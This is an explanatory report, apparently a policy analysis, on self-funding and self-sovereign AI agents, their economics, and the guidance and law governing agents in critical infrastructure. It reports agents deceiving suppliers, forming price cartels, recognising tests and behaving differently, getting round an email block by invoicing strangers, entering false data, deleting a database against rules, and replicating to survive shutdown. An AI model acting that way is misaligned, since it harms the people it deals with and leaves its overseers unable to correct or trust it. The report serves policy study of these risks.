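The paper assumes that the developer still chooses the agent's main goal, such as earning a steady income, and that the agent doesn't rewrite it. It also describes four levels, because an agent can acquire the four properties gradually.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Work on long tasks, using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
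| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company hosting it shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Survive the loss of any one host | Many hosts acting quickly, or a change it can't adapt to |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation |

An agent reaches level 3 only if new copies of it start up faster than people shut down existing ones. Hosting companies can therefore help keep an agent below level 3 by detecting its copies sooner, even if they never find all of them.

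Some existing systems have a few of these properties. Truth Terminal, for example, is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. But Qu and colleagues note that most such systems depend on one source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency, so a single change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

### The break-even condition

An agent moves from level 1 to level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

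expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + computing + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are other paid services, computing is rented servers and storage, and transactions are payment fees. Retries are the cost of repeating failed work.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It attempts 20 jobs a day at $10 each, and clients accept and pay for 30% of them, so it earns $60. The table shows its daily costs now and after the price of running the model halves. (These figures are invented.)

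| Daily cost | Now | Model at half price |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $30 | $15 |
| Tools | $5 | $5 |
| Computing | $8 | $8 |
| Transactions | $2 | $2 |
| Retries | $10 | $5 |
| Total | $55 | $35 |
| Share of jobs clients must accept | 27.5% | 17.5% |

At today's prices, the agent makes a profit of $5 a day. If clients became slightly stricter and accepted only 25% of its work, it would lose $5 a day. With cheaper models, it could cover its costs even if its work were much worse, so agents could become self-funding without becoming more capable.

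Qu and colleagues add that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time, and that one narrow line of work could be enough. They also complain that few tests measure revenue and costs together, which makes it hard to tell how close today's agents are to making a profit.

### Shops and vending machines

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner was Andon Labs, a startup preparing for a future in which AI agents run whole businesses without people, according to IntuitionLabs. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. The shop did better later that year with newer models and better tools.

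Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. In 2026 the company leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks into the experiment, too early to judge whether the café can keep paying its rent.

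Experiments in real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also built a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its account balance at the end of the year.

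In early results that Futurism reported, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

These scores leave out the cost of running the model, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports it separately. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. GPT-6 Sol's simulated profit was more than a hundred times its inference cost. But the simulation makes it very easy to get customers, because the machine already has a location and they come to it.

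Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it actually had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. In a version where several agents compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, so this behaviour can change greatly between model versions.

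Agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November in a simulation of running a vending machine. It recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customer complaints as possible tricks. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

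### Real businesses

Agents do much worse when they have to find real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business launched on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers.

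| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Fable 5.2 made the most sales, including energy reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned from them. The losses don't include the cost of running the models, so the agents were even further from breaking even than the table shows. Three days is a short time, though, and many human businesses lose money in their first week.

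An earlier trial had fewer restrictions. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 worth of inference. To break even, each would have had to earn about $150 a day.

The agents also sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began reaching people through a payment company's emailed invoices, billing strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had a goal, a deadline and a tool with few limits. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped the agent after people complained.

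### Freelance work

An agent could also earn money by doing jobs for clients online. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* tests whether agents can do such work, using 240 projects that professional freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project was worth $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

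When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that agents can't yet support themselves, but it is out of date. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Scale Labs' latest leaderboard, from October, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%.

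By a rough calculation, agents may be near break-even on this work. The average project was worth $633. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so it would earn about $100 per attempt if the projects it completed were of average value. It was allowed to spend up to $150 on each project. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3%, which on the same assumption would earn it about $53 per attempt, and its spending limit was $50.

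This calculation favors the agents because it assumes an endless supply of clients. A freelancer who delivered unusable work four times out of five would soon have terrible reviews. The index also leaves out finding clients and talking to them, which is where the agents in the business trials failed. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

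An agent that sells its work also has to recognise when the work is bad. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs looked good only because an image generator had made the picture, and the 3D model delivered with it was crude.

Newer models still fall short in ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work done at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Self-funding agents therefore look possible in a few kinds of work, but not yet in most.

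### Why money matters to infrastructure

An agent with its own money becomes more dangerous when it can use that money to obtain contracts and equipment. If it only runs a website that loses $100, it is no threat to a city.

Suppose a startup installs a large battery on the edge of a village and lets an agent run it. The agent buys electricity when it is cheap, sells it when it is expensive, and pays for rent, insurance and repairs. Two years later the founders move on to another project. The battery still earns money and the contracts renew automatically, so nobody has to decide whether the agent should continue.

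The agent could keep running after its founders lost interest, even without making a profit. If it had $10,000 and lost $5 a day, it could last about five and a half years.

Unlike the landlord and the insurer, the villagers didn't agree to do business with this agent, but they will breathe the smoke if it postpones a repair to save money and the battery catches fire. Firefighters may not be able to find anyone who knows how to disconnect the battery. San Francisco's dispatchers had a company to call during the power cut, even though they had to wait on hold.

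An agent that outlasts its sponsor can also be useful. If the battery supplies the village during power cuts, the residents may be glad that it kept working after the startup failed. But the more they rely on the battery, the harder it becomes to switch off an agent that runs it badly.

An agent can also affect the physical world without owning any machines. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. A contractor who accepts a job moving a container or opening a valve may not know the wider plan.

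When an agent causes harm, courts today look for a responsible developer or operator. This is hard if the agent has been changing its own strategies for years and its creators have disappeared. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status, so that people could sue them and the law could require them to carry insurance. But they warn that full legal personhood could help people escape blame for their agents' harm. They therefore favour a power to freeze or seize the agent's money, while people who enable or profit from the agent remain liable.

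Freezing an agent's account would work well against an online shop, but with the battery it would also stop payments to the repair company, leaving the battery next to the village without repairs. If agents ran a large share of a country's batteries, freezing all their accounts at once could cause a power shortage. To stop an agent safely, a regulator would first need someone ready to take over the equipment.

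### Ball's proposals

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. They need many of the same abilities that make ordinary agents useful. Better training might make one company's agents less likely to seek independence, but nobody can impose it on every AI company. Ball has also met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release such agents.

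Ball thinks a full ban would make things worse. An agent that couldn't work legally would still have to pay for computing power, so the ban would push it towards crime, much as drug prohibition has made the drug trade more harmful. Competition could also push agents towards crime. Ball expects them to bid down the price of online work until it barely supports them. If the agent that writes product descriptions got $5 a job instead of $10, its daily surplus of $5 would become a loss of $25, and it might make more money from fraud.

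This argument has some force, but being able to earn money legally wouldn't necessarily keep agents honest. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial were free to run lawful businesses, and within three days two of them were invoicing strangers. Qu and colleagues likewise expect that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into illegal work if that work pays better.

Ball instead proposes making agents traceable. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, somewhat like an American's Social Security number. If an agent acted for a person, everyone dealing with it could trace it to that person. Self-sovereign agents would have identifiers of their own, so businesses could refuse to deal with one that broke the law, and authorities could freeze its assets. Nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously, though people could still post anonymously on social media.

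Ball also wants to make it considerably harder for self-sovereign agents to act in the physical world. An agent with the skill to drive a bulldozer would be permitted to do so only if it were connected to a person responsible for it. Under such a rule, the agent in the village would lose control of the battery when the startup closed, unless someone else took responsibility for the agent. This seems the most useful of Ball's proposals for infrastructure, because it applies before any harm occurs and operators could enforce it at the equipment itself.

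The identity system would be much harder to build. Ball says nobody is close to having one and doubts that the US government could lead the effort successfully. The system would also have to withstand false information. During Andon Labs' business trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, although Fable 5.2 refused to. One reader of Ball's essay also commented that people can know who is accountable for a decision without knowing whether it was right.

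Another reader called it outrageous that people at AI companies describe the outcome as inevitable and claim they can stop only if someone makes them. This is a good objection to using inevitability as an excuse, since burglary is inevitable in a large city and each burglar is still to blame. Ball partly agrees, and thinks deliberately releasing these agents may one day count as a crime.

Even if self-sovereign agents are inevitable, there may be few or many of them. Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and cloud companies can't rule out such agents, but they accept that it affects how common they are. Ball accepts that their number is highly uncertain. A few could still do serious damage, as early computer viruses did, but ten million would be a very different problem from ten.

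The inevitability argument is even weaker for infrastructure. A hidden agent can send fraudulent emails without anyone's permission, but it can't run an airport or a power station unless the operator connects it to the equipment or it breaks in. An operator that chooses to connect such an agent can't reasonably claim that the result was unavoidable.

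## Official guidance and law on agents in critical infrastructure

Operators of critical infrastructure get plenty of official advice about AI agents, but few laws govern how they use them. Cyber security agencies in several countries tell operators to keep agents away from important systems, but operators are free to ignore this advice. The most detailed binding rules, in the European Union's AI Act, won't apply to infrastructure until December 2027. Even then, the Act will let an agent work without anyone approving each action.

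### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026), the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, announced guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, written with the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), mainly advises organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

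The edition from ASD's ACSC, the Australian centre, describes five groups of risk and gives imaginary examples:

- Privilege: a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent did everything.
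- Design and configuration: a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling software can use those old approvals to reach customer accounts, and then the agents that handle refunds, because nothing separates them.
- Behaviour: an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible turns off security updates, because they require a restart.
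- Structure: several agents pass tasks to each other, and a small flaw makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of computing power. Some of them start making up results, which the others accept as true.
- Accountability: several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each made part of the decision and the records are scattered, so nobody can tell which one caused the mistake.

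Some of these scenarios resemble real cases, though the scenarios aren't evidence of how often such failures happen. The PocketOS case is a clear example of the privilege problem, because the agent deleted a database using a token that staff had created to manage web addresses.

The agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and expanding its access and autonomy in stages. They say a person should approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, and the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also say agents should not be able to edit the records of their own actions.

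The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are unsure, but this can overload the reviewers, as it did in San Francisco. They suggest having agents check each other's work, which helps much less if the agents share a model.

The guidance isn't entirely consistent about high-risk work. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also explain how to control "high-stakes actions", which several agents should agree on before a person approves them. They probably mean the low-risk rule as the default and the rest as help for organisations that go further anyway. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

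### What the advice would exclude

Taken literally, the advice rules out a sovereign agent in any critical service, because nobody can run an airport without broad access to critical systems. It also conflicts with some things organisations already do:

- Amazon's engineers let Kiro change a live system with broader permissions than the company expected.
- The UAE's tax agent reviews tax records, which are sensitive even if an official makes the final decision.
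- Siemens' engineering agent helps to write control programs for refineries and chemical plants. This would be easier to defend if the agent worked on a copy that engineers tested before using it.

An agent that answers passengers' questions at Heathrow seems acceptable, as long as it has little access to personal data. Waymo's cars are probably outside the guidance, which mainly covers agents built on large language models. The FAA's routing tool only makes recommendations, so it may not count as an agent.

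The agencies ask each organisation to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, but they don't set a threshold for "low-risk". An airport could reasonably decide that a wrong ticket is a minor problem and let an agent rebook passengers. If a hundred airports each made the same decision about the same agent, its failure at all of them would be a national problem.

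### Advice on industrial equipment

In December 2025 CISA, the Australian centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. These cover older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. There are four:

1. Understand how AI can fail and train staff accordingly.
2. Use AI in a plant only where there is a good case for it.
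3. Set up governance and testing.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The firmest advice is that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants. In the resin plant from the manufacturing example, a model could explain an odd pressure reading to an engineer or propose next week's schedule, but it shouldn't decide whether to raise the pressure limit.

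The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. These designs would allow many useful applications, such as predicting when a pump will break, but would rule out most agents that adjust equipment directly.

### The UK's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

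The NCSC wants organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three arrangements: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts after a person approves each step, or the agent acts alone. The NCSC doesn't forbid the third arrangement, which a sovereign agent uses, but expects stronger controls as autonomy increases.

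Organisations shouldn't rely only on the safeguards built into a model, because people or agents may get around them. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to what the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity, passwords that expire quickly, and a named person responsible for it.

The agency, quoted in CIR Magazine's *NCSC* article, says organisations should also be able to stop an agent immediately, or "pull the plug". If necessary, they should cut it off from the network and from the computers that run its model.

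### Ten practices for agents that act without instructions

In October 2026, the US bodies CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which agents do things nobody told them to do. It uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but its definition would fit many ordinary AI agents.

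The practices follow the stages of an incident:

- Prepare: (1) build technical controls and (2) train and organise staff.
- Detect: (3) monitor for unexpected activity and (4) check that the monitors work and that nobody can tamper with them.
- Respond: (5) keep and analyse evidence and (6) stop the activity.
- Recover: (7) strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- Report: (8) work with the people affected, (9) tell the government and (10) inform the public.

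Under the first practice, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. They should limit each agent's access, watch all its network traffic, and look for ways the agent could copy its own model or run it somewhere unmonitored. That last precaution would also make it harder for an agent to become self-sovereign.

The practices are voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test models. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, so an airport or power company could use them.

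An event is a "control incident" only if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions breach the limits its operator set or weaken human oversight. The harm can be physical, financial or digital. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA treat its actions as instructed, so the agent isn't the primary cause of a control incident.

| Event | Control incident? |
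|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Yes |
| The PocketOS agent deletes a database against written rules | Probably |
| A criminal uses stolen credentials to make an agent cancel flights | No, because someone instructed it |
| Waymo's cars wait for staff and block the road | No, because they followed their design |
| Ordering agents all stock up after the same storm warning | No, because ordering stock was their job |

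The last two events show that agents can disrupt a whole service without a control incident. An operator that looks only for disobedient agents could miss many of the failures that matter most for infrastructure.

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do ask organisations to work with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But because they are voluntary, a company can't use them to demand help when someone else's agent has entered its systems.

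Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, that CISA had separately issued guidance on defending against attacks that use AI. The guidance helps infrastructure operators protect themselves from other people's agents, but doesn't cover how much authority to give their own.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Suppliers of high-risk systems ("providers") must manage risks, test the systems, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them ("deployers") must follow the instructions, monitor the systems and assign people to oversee them.

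These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The table shows how the amended Act treats the kinds of services discussed so far.

| Use of AI | Treatment | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic management, or in critical digital infrastructure | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
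| Deciding who receives essential public benefits and services, or dispatching ambulances and fire crews | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Many uses in policing, asylum, border control and courts | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices, if the product needs an outside safety assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in factory machinery | Similar requirements through machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
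| Safety components in aviation | Through aviation law | When the EU adopts new aviation rules |
| Ordering stock, rebooking passengers, most tax administration | Usually not high-risk | No date |

Whether much of the infrastructure in the first row is covered depends on the term "safety component". Suppose a water company uses two agents. One monitors pipe pressure and closes a valve before a main bursts, so it is clearly a safety component. The other schedules the pumps to run when electricity is cheap.

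The July regulation makes the second agent harder to classify. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The supplier determines that purpose, and making a service more efficient or automating it doesn't count. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. The pumping agent might therefore still be high-risk if it could empty a reservoir that supplies a hospital.

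A supplier could argue that the Act's infrastructure category covers only systems *intended* as safety components. Until regulators or courts settle this, suppliers have a reason to market an agent as a way to save electricity, even if it runs a whole water network.

The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks or preparing material for a person's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document why it applies. An agent that sorts benefit applications by date would probably qualify, but one that decides who receives benefits would not.

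The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, even though Robodebt's purpose was to reclaim benefits. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and Robodebt divided a year's income by 26. The UK's flight-plan software wouldn't be covered either. An agency could therefore avoid the Act by using a crude formula instead of a more accurate AI model.

### Older systems

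High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type of system rather than individual copies, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a water-management agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to other water companies afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

The exemption may not last long for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model and a new model would probably count as a significant change. The exemption also gives suppliers some reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

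### Human oversight under the Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect problems, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training, competence and authority.

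Under the Act, oversight must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, but a person doesn't have to approve each action. A sovereign agent could lawfully manage a city's water supply if its operator showed that people could supervise and stop it. The Act doesn't specify how many overseers an operator needs for a given number of decisions, so regulators will have to decide when oversight is no longer effective.

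The requirement to stop "in a safe state" could be one of the most useful for infrastructure. The supplier of an agent that balances an electricity grid would probably have to include an automatic rule that takes over when the agent stops, or give staff enough time to take over themselves.

Suppliers must also report serious incidents, within two days of learning of them if they cause "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. Engineers ended the AWS outage of October 2025 within a day, so suppliers might not have to report a similar outage caused by an AI agent unless it also seriously harmed people or property.

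Breaking the main duties for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the July regulation extended this to somewhat larger firms. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry may face no fine.

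The General Data Protection Regulation, another EU law, already limits automated decisions more directly. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises, so a government can still automate benefits if its parliament agrees and the law protects people's rights.

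### How the EU handles aviation

The EU has left EASA, its aviation safety regulator, in charge of the sector. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to an AI system that controls air traffic, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

The July regulation extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, seven articles contain the new paragraph. The additions have applied since 27 July 2026, but they bind the Commission, so an airport or air traffic company won't have new duties until the Commission adopts detailed rules.

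The advantages of this arrangement are that aviation regulators understand why an aircraft can't stop mid-flight when its software can't determine what to do, and that they already approve equipment before anyone uses it. The disadvantage is that "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom to depart from the AI Act, so nobody can tell how strict the rules will be until the Commission writes them.

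An agent that rebooks passengers or assigns hotel rooms has no obvious safety function, so these rules probably won't affect it. If the same agent also controlled boarding bridges, part of its work might come under aviation or machinery law. The airport would then have to work out which law applied to each of the agent's actions.

### Montana's law

In the United States, Montana has a law specifically about AI that controls critical infrastructure, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), an organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A plan written under federal rules also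 meets this requirement.

The organisation has to write this policy after deploying the system, but the Act sets no deadline. A power company could give an AI system control of a substation months before considering the risks. The Act doesn't require the company to show the policy to anyone, test it or follow it, and it includes no penalty.

It is also unclear which systems the duty covers. A system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act doesn't define that term. The Act excludes some systems, such as those for narrow procedural tasks.

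An earlier, stronger version of the Montana bill would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to review and test, every year, a plan for running the facility without AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

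The annual test may have been the greater loss, because it would have shown whether the fallback worked.

The Act's main purpose is to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Requiring a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure counts as such an interest, but a state agency that limited an agent's autonomy might have to defend the limit in court. Public safety would be a strong defence, especially for a dam or a power station.

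### Comparable laws elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport and government decisions that affect the public. Companies that develop or provide such systems must manage the risks, have people supervise the systems, and keep records of their safety measures.

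The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A company that breaks its duties for high-impact AI would normally first receive an order to correct the problem, and pay a fine only if it ignored the order.

The UAE's decree-law on AI in federal bodies limits autonomy more directly than the EU or Korean laws, because it bars AI from exercising discretionary powers. It applies only to the federal government, so it wouldn't stop a private company from letting an agent run a port.

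### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | What triggers it | Does it limit autonomy? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents, May 2026 | Nobody | Building or using AI agents | Advises low-risk tasks only and human approval of high-impact actions | None |
| Principles for operational technology, December 2025 | Nobody | Adding AI to industrial equipment | Advises against language models making safety decisions | None |
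| UK advice, August 2026 | Nobody | Building or running AI agents | Advises only as much autonomy as the task needs | None |
| Ten US practices, October 2026 | Nobody | Training or testing very capable agents, and possibly using them | No, but advises limits on access and a way to stop the agent | None |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems | A high-risk use | No, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
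| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Organisations using critical AI at infrastructure facilities | AI controlling all or part of a facility | No | None in the Act |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or provide AI | A high-impact use | No, but people must supervise the system | 30 million won |

The laws that carry penalties allow agents a great deal of autonomy, and the strictest advice on autonomy is not legally binding. None of the three laws in the table limits how many actions an agent may take before a person reviews them, though some people have proposed such limits.

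Voluntary guidance can still matter, because an insurer might refuse to cover a company that ignores it, a government could include it in contracts, and a court might use it to decide whether an operator was careless. But an operator under pressure to cut costs can adopt the easy parts, such as separate passwords for each agent, and leave out the human approvals that would slow the work.

### What the laws miss

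No law in the table clearly covers the agents that order food and medicine for shops and hospitals. Ordering stock isn't a safety function in the usual sense, and the AI Act doesn't list logistics as a high-risk area. The joint guidance would apply, but it focuses on cyber security, so a hospital could follow all of it and still have an agent that hoards medicine at the first sign of a shortage.

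The rebooking agent at a hundred airports is in a similar position. Airlines would still owe passengers whatever compensation the law provides, and EU cybersecurity law requires many transport companies to manage risks to their computer systems. These rules would encourage each airport to keep its own installation working, but they wouldn't require anyone to assess what would happen if all hundred failed at once.

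The AI Act does take breadth of use into account for general-purpose models, the kind that companies build many different products on. It presumes that such a model has a high impact on the European market if the supplier makes it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can use this as one criterion for deciding that a model poses systemic risk, in which case its developer must assess and reduce that risk. But the Act counts business users across the whole economy, so a model that ran every large airport in Europe could fall well below the threshold, with only a few hundred business users.

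Self-sovereign agents create a different problem, because all three laws place duties on a supplier or an organisation that uses the agent. If the startup that installed the battery outside the village no longer exists, a regulator may have nobody it can fine or order to act. The landlord or the grid company could still disconnect the battery, but neither agreed to oversee the agent.

The laws also offer little protection against an obedient agent whose operator gives it unlawful orders, since they rely on the operator to oversee it. Under the American practices, an action isn't a control incident if the operator instructed it. The AI Act bans some abuses, including certain kinds of social scoring, but it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where an unlawful order could do the most harm.

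## Whether highly autonomous agents should be kept out of critical infrastructure

Some researchers want governments to limit how many actions an agent may take before a person reviews them, or to stop companies from building the most autonomous agents. Others think such limits would do little good and would rather make sure that essential services can keep running if an agent fails.

### The argument for limits

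The case for keeping highly autonomous agents out of critical infrastructure rests on four premises:

1. Testing can't rule out serious failures.
2. In critical infrastructure, a serious failure can harm a very large number of people.
3. Once a service depends on agents, its operator can't quickly go back to running it without them.
4. Limits on autonomy cost less before operators adopt agents than afterwards.

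If all four are true, governments have good reason to act now, before airports and water companies come to depend on agents.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of ordinary software and of people. Language models are harder to assess because they may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending machine simulation. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out that an agent could also behave well until a fixed date, by which time it is already in use. But no operator can rule out failure in any system, so a limit on agents needs a stronger reason, either that the agent would fail too often given the harm it could do or that nobody can tell how often it will fail.

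The second premise fits some jobs much better than others. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), notes that a faulty model at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a water utility could leave the pipes dry. However, the same utility might use an agent to answer billing questions, and that agent can't stop the water. The premise therefore supports limits on particular functions more than limits on whole sectors.

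The third premise has some historical support. Pendleton and colleagues say that utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. They expect AI to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course as it replaces human workers. But an operator can slow this process by having staff regularly run the service themselves.

The fourth premise is harder to assess. Suppose an agent would save a water company €10 million a year. Waiting two years to adopt it would cost the company €20 million. If the company adopts the agent at once, lets its control room staff go and then discovers that the agent is unsafe, rebuilding the manual operation would cost €200 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of such a discovery is above 10%, but only if someone else uses the agent in the meantime and two years is long enough to reveal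 the problem.

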